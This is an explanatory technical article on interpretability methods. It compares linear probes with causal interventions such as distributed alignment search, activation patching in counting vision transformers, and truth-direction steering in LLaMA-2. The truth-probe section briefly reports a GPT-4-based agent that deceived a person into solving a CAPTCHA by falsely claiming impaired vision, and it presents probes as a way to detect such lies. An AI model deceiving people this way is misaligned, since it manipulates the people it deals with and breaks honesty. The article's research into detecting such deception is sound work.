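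To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to keep track of a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing symbol $x$, then the belief state after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

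where multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees an A moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the belief state becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Plotted in a triangle, the belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on these symbols and used ordinary least squares to predict the belief state from its 64 final activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal. A fit to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the probe was evidently not producing the fractal from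 unrelated activations. They noted that they had not tested whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

In Mess3, the belief state and the probabilities of the next symbol can each be computed from the other. A network that predicts well must therefore carry this information to its output in some form. The regression does not show whether the directions it fits carry it.

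### How much weight a direction gets

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out which directions a regression favours and then tested probes of both kinds by intervention. Their derivation describes the activations by their principal directions. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the one with the most variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of input $j$ along one of them and $f_j$ the value to predict, both with their means subtracted. The weight $w$ on this direction minimises

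$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing both sides by the number of inputs $n$ turns the sums into a variance $\sigma^2$ and a covariance:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

For ordinary least squares, $\lambda$ is 0, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A direction that hardly varies can then get a large weight even if its covariance with the target is small. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has some chance covariance with it, typically about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Its weight is therefore about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. Under ridge regression, the denominator can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight goes to zero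 instead.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and the target has a variance of 1. The network uses one direction with high variance. Another direction has very low variance and is unrelated to the target, but the two have a small covariance in the sample, of the size typically produced by chance.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight, least squares | Weight, ridge with $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
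| High variance | 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.399 |
| Low variance | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0099 |

Least squares gives the irrelevant direction two and a half times as much weight as the one the network uses, while ridge regression gives it about a fortieth as much.

A real layer has many low-variance directions. With 100 like the one in the table, least squares reaches an $R^2$ of about 0.65 on the inputs used for fitting and 0.63 on new ones, while ridge regression gets 0.64 on both. The scores are almost the same, but the two probes point in very different directions. The direction that the network uses accounts for 94% of the squared weight in the ridge probe and for 0.16% in the least-squares probe. (The theory of Canatar and colleagues rests on the same shrinkage of weak directions, but it concerns how well a regression predicts rather than where its weights point.)

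When $\lambda$ is very large, ridge regression divides each direction's covariance with the target by almost the same number, so the weights become proportional to the covariances. A direction with high variance but no relation to the target therefore still gets almost no weight.

The formula also applies to covariance that isn't due to chance. If a low-variance direction has a weak but real relation to the target, more data won't remove its large weight, whether or not the network uses the direction.

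### Steering beliefs and swapping birth years

Emneby and colleagues measured intervention faithfulness by the average squared error of the network's output over $N$ interventions, which they call the intervention loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|y_i - g(f_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2.$$

In intervention $i$, the experimenter tries to change the variable from $f_i$ to $f_i+\delta_i$. The network then outputs $y_i$. The function $g$ gives the correct output for any value of the variable. The loss is zero if every intervention is perfectly faithful.

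The first test used the trained network of Shai and colleagues. Emneby and colleagues ran all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols through it and weighted each by its probability, so chance covariance played no part. They fitted probes for the belief state and then changed the activations by the smallest amount that would shift the probe's prediction to a chosen new belief. For a probe with a single weight vector $w$ and a desired change $\delta$ in its prediction, the activations change by

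$$\Delta a = \frac{\delta\,w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The experiment compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with those implied by the new belief, for 496 target beliefs and three starting points. Using a probe with huge weights to edit the activations may have little effect on the network, because a tiny edit is enough to change the probe's prediction. If the probe's weight on some direction is 1,000, moving the activations by 0.001 along that direction changes the prediction by 1.

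The second test built on *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024). That paper used partial least squares, the method behind Brain-Score, to find directions in Llama 2 that predict the birth year the model gives for a person. Pushing the activations along one of these directions moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper from the correct 1902 to anything between 1880 and 2012. Emneby and colleagues chose birth years because a direction that changes the answer is known to exist, so a probe that fails to change it has missed that direction.

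Llama-2-7B received the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, each followed by "was born in 19", so the next token is the decade digit. The probes predicted the true birth year from the 4,096 layer 8 activations at the last token of the name. The output measure was the expected decade, which is the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the model's probability for each.

The intervention takes two people, for instance a base person born in the 1920s and a source person born in the 1980s. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces the base person's component along $v$ with the source person's:

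$$\Delta a = (v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

If the model reads birth years from $v$, the expected decade should move from about 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source person's decade.

The made-up example shows how a swap along an accurate probe can fail. Suppose two people's activations differ only along the direction the network uses. A swap along the probe's direction moves the coordinate on that direction part of the way to the source person's value, by a fraction equal to the direction's share of the probe's squared weight. The ridge probe would move it 94% of the way, and the least-squares probe would move it 0.16%.

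### Learning a direction from interventions

To see how good a single direction could be, Emneby and colleagues needed one chosen for its effects. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It requires an explicit account of the computation that predicts the output after any swap, and works as follows:

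1. Pick a base input and a source input, and use the account to work out what the output should be if one variable took its value from the source.
2. Rotate both activation vectors, replace the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the predicted one.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

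The rotation matters because a variable may be spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes whether two inputs are both true and has a hidden layer that rotates the inputs by 20 degrees. Swapping one hidden unit gives wrong answers for some pairs of inputs, but every swap works if the rotation is undone first. They also trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. Using DAS, they found coordinates for the two equality relations where up to 100% of swaps had the predicted result, compared with at most 73% when they swapped groups of individual units.

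Because DAS searches for effects, it might create some that have little to do with how a network normally works. Geiger and colleagues tested this on untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS could not improve the results of swaps in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

In the study of probes, DAS learned one direction for birth years and two coordinates for beliefs. Two are enough because the three belief probabilities sum to 1. DAS was trained on the effects of interventions, with no reward for decoding, while the probes were fitted only to decode.

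### The best decoder has no effect

For each network, Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen values of $\lambda$ and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. The probe loss in the table is the mean squared decoding error on the data used for the fit. For DAS, this loss comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards. The table also gives the variance of the activations along the direction found. For belief states, the angle is the larger of the two angles between the planes.

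| Variable | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief state | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Belief state | Ridge, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Belief state | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Birth year | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge, $\lambda=10^4$ | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
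| Birth year | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

Least squares decodes birth years and belief states most accurately, but intervening with its probes doesn't control either variable. For birth years, its $R^2$ is 0.93, compared with 0.75 for ridge regression and 0.31 for DAS. Its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while ridge regression and DAS roughly halve that loss. On the belief-state task, the ridge probe's intervention loss is about 110 times lower than least squares', although its decoding error is about 40 times higher.

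DAS was trained on the intervention loss, so its low score is expected. The better evidence is that the ridge probes ended up close to the DAS direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but at an angle of 26.3°, about 80% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The ridge probes were fitted only to decode, and intervention data only helped to choose among a dozen of them. In Llama, increasing $\lambda$ turned the probe steadily from the least-squares direction towards the DAS direction, then away again once the penalty became too strong.

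High variance alone doesn't explain the ridge probe's success. Llama's activations vary about 6,700 times more along their first principal direction than along the probe's direction, and the probe makes little use of that first direction.

The weights of the least-squares probes lie where the derivation predicts. In Llama, 97% of the principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. To check whether directions with no individual effect might have one in combination, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the 100 principal directions with the most weight in the least-squares probe. They found no combination that changed the output, but the check is incomplete because those 100 directions account for only about 35% of the probe's squared weight. In the belief-state network, seven directions account for over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight, and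 the search there also found no combination that changed the output.

The belief-state result is less general than it looks, because a single principal direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ holds 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small is probably just rounding error in the network's arithmetic. The probe uses activations that the network has just normalised to a fixed average, which leaves one direction with no real variation. Even a tiny penalty, or dropping such directions before the fit, would remove this part of the problem. It wouldn't necessarily produce a faithful probe, since the other heavily weighted directions had no effect either.

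### Why held-out data catches one bad probe and not the other

Emneby and colleagues also fitted probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. For birth years, the least-squares probe's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge probe's rises only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the belief-state task, the least-squares probe still has the lower held-out loss, at 0.00043 against 0.0049 for the ridge probe. A researcher who chose between these two belief-state probes by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the least-squares probe, even though steering with it has virtually no effect.

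The Llama result may mostly reflect the amount of data. Suppose the best possible linear probe has an error of $s^2$. Under a standard approximation, least squares with $d$ weights and $n$ examples has an error of about $s^2(1-d/n)$ on the examples it was fitted to and $s^2/(1-d/n)$ on new ones. With 4,096 weights fitted to all 8,000 names, the reported loss of 0.067 implies that $s^2$ is about 0.14. For a fit to 6,400 names, the approximation then predicts a loss of 0.05 on those names and 0.38 on new ones, which matches the reported losses.

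Nobody has run the experiment with larger samples, but if the approximation also holds for them, the least-squares probe would match the ridge probe on new names at about 8,000 training names. With 20,000, its held-out loss would be about 0.17, well below the ridge probe's 0.28. In Llama, as in the belief-state network, the less faithful probe would then predict held-out data better. The least-squares probe might also become more faithful with more names, because chance covariance would shrink.

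Gurnee and Tegmark avoided the worst case by using ridge regression, but cross-validation picks the penalty $\lambda$ that gives the best decoding, and the resulting probe may not find the direction the model uses. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying a range of penalties and choosing by intervention loss. They don't report how well a cross-validated ridge probe would have controlled the output, although that comparison would be the most useful for judging existing studies.

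### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had found a version of this problem years earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) considered decoders that predict a person's mental state from brain recordings. People often assumed that the channels (electrodes or voxels) with large weights carried the signal. That assumption can be wrong, and a surgeon who relied on it to choose where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

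In one of their examples, the first of two channels averages +1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier uses the second channel only to cancel noise, yet gives it twice the weight of the first. Canceling the noise raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

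The same recordings also illustrate the weight formula. Their two principal directions have variances of 3.30 and 0.12. The second direction's covariance with the condition is only about a tenth of the first's, but its weight is 1.17, compared with 0.45 for the first. This small covariance is real and would appear in any new sample, so least squares can put its largest weight on a low-variance direction even without sampling noise, as it did in the belief-state network.

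Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the decoder's weights, which they call a filter, into an activation pattern that shows how strongly each channel expresses the decoded signal. For a single target,

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat{s}}^2},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the recordings and $\sigma_{\hat{s}}^2$ is the variance of the decoder's output. In the example, the channels have variances of 3.27 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which correctly assigns the whole signal to the first channel.

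They also argued that regularization does not make decoder weights interpretable, which at first seems to contradict Emneby and colleagues. In simulations with 64 channels, an unpenalised classifier's weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44. A penalty on squared weights, tuned by cross-validation, raised the correlation to 0.76, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The penalty helped, but not enough to make the weights a reliable guide to the signal's location.

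The two results fit together because the activation pattern of a least-squares decoder is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target. Ridge weights approach the direction of these covariances as $\lambda$ grows, so a stronger penalty gradually turns a filter into a pattern. The first component of partial least squares also points along them, which may partly explain why the directions Heinzerling and Inui found could change the model's answers.

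But a network doesn't necessarily use the pattern either. In Llama, the intervention loss rose again when $\lambda$ was too large. Heinzerling and Inui found that their first component changed Popper's birth year less consistently than their fifth. Covariance with the target also reflects anything correlated with it, and birth years probably correlate with professions, nationalities and first names. Haufe and colleagues warn of the same problem in brain data, where a pattern for one process also highlights channels that reflect a correlated process.

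### How far the result extends

Emneby and colleagues tested one language model, on one property, in the layer where interventions worked best. They also reported the ridge probe's intervention loss on the same data they had used to choose $\lambda$. With only a dozen candidate values, this probably makes the ridge probe look slightly better than it is, but it can't account for a halving of the loss.

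Even the DAS direction gave only partial control. After a swap along it, the expected decade still missed the source person's by about 2.5 decades (the square root of 6.42). Some of this error would remain after a perfect swap, because the model doesn't predict everyone's birth decade correctly. A single direction may also be too simple. Heinzerling and Inui generally needed two to six dimensions to capture nearly all the information their regressions could find about a numeric property. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fits curved representations of time in the same model, which a straight line can only approximate.

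The intervention loss also doesn't measure side effects. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed activations along the direction for one property, answers about other properties changed too. In Llama 2 13B, the size of the push had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with the targeted answer and 0.58 with the others. In the 7-billion-parameter version, which Emneby and colleagues used, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born later should also die later. But the small gap suggests that some of these directions encode something like "a larger number" in general. A swap could shift the birth decade as intended through such a direction.

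Choosing $\lambda$ by intervention requires knowing the correct output for each changed value. Researchers know this for belief states and birth years, but not for many other properties they want to probe. Where they do know it, they could also run DAS directly. The ridge probe has the advantage of using intervention data to choose only one number, $\lambda$, which leaves much less room to find a direction that has the right effect for the wrong reason.

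The derivation also covers only continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers. There is some evidence that classifiers have a similar problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that concept probes pick up directions that are predictive but have little influence on later processing. Restricting the probes to directions with more influence made them much better for steering the model and largely preserved their accuracy. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes a probe for hallucinations, or made-up statements, whose accuracy changed by at most 0.8% when the penalty varied by a factor of 10,000, so accuracy would be little help in choosing a penalty there. Steering along the probe's direction failed to correct the hallucinations, though the experiment tried only one layer and one position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across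 Language Models?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison for yes-or-no concepts. It varies only $\lambda$, uses each resulting direction both as a probe and for steering, and compares the directions at a fixed level of side effects.

The least-squares probe's failure does not mean that networks ignore belief states, since the ridge probe and DAS both steered the small transformer almost as the theory predicts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on interacting agents and replaced its representation of one agent's beliefs with a different one. The resulting predictions were almost as close to the correct Bayesian ones as the network's ordinary predictions were. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends such interventions to large language models. It notes that a belief state includes information about the next token, so changing it could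 alter the output through that information alone. The paper therefore also changed the beliefs in ways that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged, and found that these changes had a distinctive effect on the model's later representations.

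## Counting in vision models: where a number can be read and where it matters

The birth-year experiments compared directions within a single activation vector. A transformer computes many such vectors for each input, and a variable may be decodable from some but used in others. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, mapped where the count is decodable and where it is used in a small vision model that counts objects. They tested each site by replacing its whole activation vector, so their results don't depend on having found the right direction.

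### From image patches to an answer

A vision transformer handles an image as a sequence of pieces. The standard design, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, works as follows:

1. Cut the image into square patches. With patches 32 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49.
2. Turn each patch into a vector with a learned linear map, and add a vector that marks its position. The result is a token, like the tokens for words in a language model.
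3. Add one more token, the class token, which starts out the same for every image.
4. Pass all the tokens through a series of layers. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from the others, and a small network then processes each token separately.
5. Compute the answer from the class token's final vector alone.

After the last layer, tokens other than the class token can't affect the answer, whatever a probe finds in them. Before that, they can affect it only by passing information to the class token through attention, either directly or via other tokens.

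### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts for a language model, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in":

1. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt, but at one chosen site overwrite the activations with the saved ones.
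3. Let the rest of the network run as usual, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every site of interest.

The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any change in the output must come from that difference.

The direction of patching also matters. The clean input is the one that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted input is an altered version of it. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the site is necessary. If the behaviour requires two components, restoring only one does not bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If the components are redundant, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one has no effect. Some models also have backup components that take over when an experimenter disrupts the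 usual one. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

### Squares and rectangles

Huang and Chang used a vision transformer with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. They trained it further to count from one to ten on images of black squares, which fill one patch each, and black rectangles, which fill three. There were 100 images for each count. The network counted correctly in every image, including the quarter held out for testing.

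In their main example, the clean image contains objects A and B, and the corrupted image contains only A. They patched in both directions at B's location, at A's location and at the class token, and measured the difference between the network's scores for "two" and "one". They also fitted linear probes that predicted the count from a single token.

| Token | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
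|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Probe accuracy | Low | Rising | Above 90% |
| Object | Patching changes the answer | Yes, at B's location | Yes, at A's location | No |
| Class | Probe accuracy | Low | Rises above 90% | High |
| Class | Patching changes the answer | No | No | Yes |

The early effect at B's location occurs because the patch adds or deletes an object before the network has counted. The effect at A's location is more surprising, because A looks the same in both images and its two activation vectors can differ only in what attention has brought in from elsewhere. Yet in the middle layers, replacing one vector with the other changed the answer from "one" to "two", and the reverse replacement changed it from "two" to "one".

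Someone who relied on probes here would overstate the role of the final-layer object tokens and understate the role of the middle-layer ones. The count can still be read from the final-layer object tokens, but they no longer affect the answer. They would also overstate the role of the class token, since its count is readable several layers before patching the token has any effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention carries information about the count from the object tokens to the class token during the middle layers. Until this transfer is finished, later layers can still change what the class token holds. Afterwards, the object tokens still contain the count, but the network doesn't use it.

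Images with more objects complicate this account. Huang and Chang took a clean image with four objects and a corrupted one with only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's token raised the answer from one to two in layers 6 to 8 (of layers 0 to 11). Patching one square's token as well raised it to three in layers 6 and 7. Patching the rectangle and any two squares never gave four. Huang and Chang take this to confirm that the middle-layer tokens hold only a rough count. But the answer would also be between one and four if every token held an exact count and the class token averaged them, because the unpatched tokens would still hold the old count. The low probe accuracy is only weak evidence against this alternative, because each probe had about 750 training examples for vectors of 768 numbers and might have generalised poorly even if the count was linearly encoded.

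Averaging could also explain why patching has no effect in the final layers, where probes can read the count from background tokens as well. If the class token still drew on all 49 image tokens, replacing a few of them would hardly change the answer. Patching every image token at once would test this explanation. *Getting to the Point* (2026) did this in larger models that answer questions about images and found that it no longer changed the count in their final layers. *Counting Circuits* (2026) found a similar shift away from the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where they strongly influenced the count in layers below 15. The correct number became the model's top candidate for its next word only around layers 27 and 28.

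### Why a probe can miss a site that matters

One possible reason is nonlinear coding, as with the unit that stored two features as their difference. A linear probe can even miss such a variable completely. If it is the product of two units $u$ and $v$ that are independently +1 or −1, no linear probe explains any of its variance, but the next layer can compute it exactly:

$$uv=\text{ReLU}(u+v)+\text{ReLU}(-u-v)-1.$$

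Geiger and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello that seemed to represent the colours of the discs nonlinearly. Later work found that a linear probe can read whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc's colour is the product of that variable and whose turn it is, so colour was the wrong target for the first probes. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure better than comparable linear ones.

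The information may also be spread over many tokens. For example, suppose there are ten positions, each filled half the time, and each has a token that encodes only whether that position is filled. A single token would explain only 10% of the variance in the count, but changing it would always change the count by one. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested for this by hiding the tokens of one to five black stones from a model's attention, on the reasoning that the count should drop by the number of hidden stones. The study concluded that these tokens drive the count. However, *Where To Look?* (2026) found tokens that strongly affected several models' answers but did not consistently coincide with the object in question.

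A site may instead hold an intermediate quantity. A network could count the squares and rectangles by computing

$$\text{objects}=\text{black patches}-2\times\text{rectangles},$$

with the two quantities stored at different sites. If the numbers of squares and rectangles vary independently and equally, the number of rectangles explains half the variance in the number of objects. The relationship is positive, since images with more rectangles tend to have more objects. But raising the stored number of rectangles by one, without touching the other site, lowers the answer by two. A probe for the number of objects would get even the direction of the effect wrong.

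Patching would show that both sites matter, but not what either one holds, because it replaces everything in the vector that differs between the two inputs. When Huang and Chang removed an object, they reduced both the count and the black area, so A's token might have carried information about either. Two images with the same black area but different counts could distinguish these possibilities. For example, three separate squares and one rectangle can each fill three patches. Patching between these images would leave the answer unchanged at a site that holds only the black area, but should change it at a site that holds the count. Probes can help suggest which quantities to separate this way.

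### Chameleon and BAGEL

Much larger models also show a mismatch between decodability and causal effect. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on text and images use what they learned from images when they reason about space in text alone. They computed the difference between a model's average text and image vectors, removed this direction from the activations during text-only tasks, and compared how much performance fell on spatial and logical tasks.

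In Chameleon-7B, the spatial task was to follow a list of moves and say whether they lead back to the start. Removing the direction at layer 5 cut accuracy from 42% to 14%, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 6 points. Removing it at layer 20 had no effect. A linear probe could tell the two tasks apart perfectly at all 32 layers, so its accuracy did not show where the direction mattered.

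Zhang and colleagues point out that this is partly because the two tasks use different words, which makes them easy to distinguish at any depth. The researchers therefore fitted other probes within the spatial task, to predict whether a route ends ahead of or behind its start. At layer 5, a probe on the full activations was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. The direction they had removed predicted such details of the route poorly.

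The drop in accuracy to 14% is also hard to interpret. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so a model that had lost only its information about the route should not score that low. The removal probably also affected whether the model gave a usable answer.

BAGEL has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, both connected to the same language model. A probe that used only the activations' position along the understanding pathway's direction could tell the two tasks apart with 73% accuracy at layer 27, but removing this direction did not selectively damage the spatial task. Removing 16 directions did more harm, though it lowered accuracy more on the control tasks (32 points) than on the spatial ones (20 points). Removing the generation pathway's direction was more selective, and damaged spatial tasks by 17 points more than control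 tasks. At the same strength, however, it also lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 54 points.

The opposite mismatch appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, the direction distinguished the two tasks with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 83%. But removing it at that layer lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 76 percentage points and left accuracy on a logical task almost unchanged.

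### Checking that an intervention can work

The null result for BAGEL's understanding pathway may mean that the model does not use the information for spatial reasoning in particular, or that it uses the information in a form that these removals did not isolate. A positive control helps to distinguish such explanations by applying the same intervention where it should have an effect.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, included one in a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. Other researchers had decoded final answers from activations during the reasoning and concluded that the model had already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon suspected that some probes instead pick up the word the model is about to write. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and probed its activations just before it first named a wrong one.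 The probes predicted that name with 97% accuracy, but the final answer with only 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. (With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate.)

Han, Kim and Jeon then tried to change the model's answer by pushing the activations at layer 20 in the direction that most increased a probe's preference for another candidate. As a check, they first applied the push at the position where the model writes its answer. A working push should have had an effect there, but it changed none of 400 answers. At other positions it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the push was affecting the network. Because the check had failed, they drew no conclusion for or against a causal effect.

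This was right because how much a null result shows depends on how often the intervention detects real effects. Suppose a site has a 50% chance of mattering, and the intervention never produces a false positive. If the intervention detects 90% of real effects, a null result lowers the chance that the site matters to 9%. If it detects only 5%, a null result lowers that chance only to 49%.

In a later exploratory test, they replaced the whole layer 20 vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another candidate's name. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer almost never changed. But nobody has shown that this intervention can change the final answer, so its stability is weak evidence that it doesn't depend on the replaced information.

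Huang and Chang's experiments include positive controls. Patching object tokens in earlier layers changes the answer, as does patching the class token in the final layers, so a faulty procedure does not explain why patching object tokens in the final layers has no effect. The control is less direct in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), where removing the directions that encode nesting depth had almost no effect, but blocking a single attention connection made the network fail. That failure shows that the network is easy to break, but not that removing directions would have revealed a dependence on depth if there were one.

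*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how often an ablation test detects directions that should matter. The study split the activations of small language models into learned features and matched each feature with the next token it most strongly accompanied. A feature passed the test if ablating it harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. As positive controls, the study ablated the direction that most directly influenced the model's score for the token. The test detected 90% of these directions in two of the four settings. In the other two, ablating them often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

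In the two validated settings, 40% of the features passed, compared with none of the matched controls. If the test detects 90% of real effects, about 44% of the features have the proposed effect. The true share may be higher, because the control directions were chosen for their strong influence and ordinary features may have effects that are harder to detect. The pass rate also depends on the intervention. Across all four settings, 45% of the features passed when ablated, and 65% passed when activated where they were normally inactive. A quarter of the features failed the ablation test but passed the activation test.

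## Truth in a language model: what a truth probe reads and what drives the answer

Truth is probably the variable people would most like to read from a language model, because they often can't check its statements themselves. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions an agent based on GPT-4 that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have impaired vision, after writing that it should make up an excuse. A probe that detects when a model represents its own statement as false might catch such cases.

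We have some reason to expect a language model to represent truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-layer toy transformer trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helps predict such text, and the transformer learned to separate them linearly.

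### Truth or likely text

The first truth probes appeared around 2023. Azaria and Mitchell fitted nonlinear classifiers to activations for true and false statements, and Li and colleagues fitted linear ones. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels and looks for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that the classifiers had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

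A truth probe may be detecting how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. "The city of Paris is in France", for example, is both true and likely. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about what Spanish words mean. The correlation was −0.89 for the negated versions, because a false statement such as "The city of Paris is not in France" still ends with the most likely word.

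To separate truth from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark fitted some probes to text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. On datasets where likely statements tend to be false, these probes did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false. Probes fitted to comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations in the two larger models tested. This is good evidence that the comparison probes detect something more general than whether text is likely. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it could still be something close to truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed.

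### Making false statements count as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions, first using activation patching to find where to intervene. The prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and they patched in activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Patching mattered at the city's name, the statement's last word and full stop, and the position where the model answers.

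At these sites they added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that the probe would read the average false statement as the average true one. If $D$ is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's output, the effect on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, after}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}.$$

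If $D$ is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the addition raises the value for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The table gives the effects for LLaMA-2-13B on the Spanish translations.

| Probe fitted to | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
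| City locations and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The difference of means is the average activation vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. It points in the same direction as a ridge probe with a very strong penalty. Logistic regression gives a different direction because it cancels other variation, as the brain-imaging decoders did. The logistic probe fitted to number comparisons classified these same Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy, but moving the activations along its direction barely changed the model's answers.

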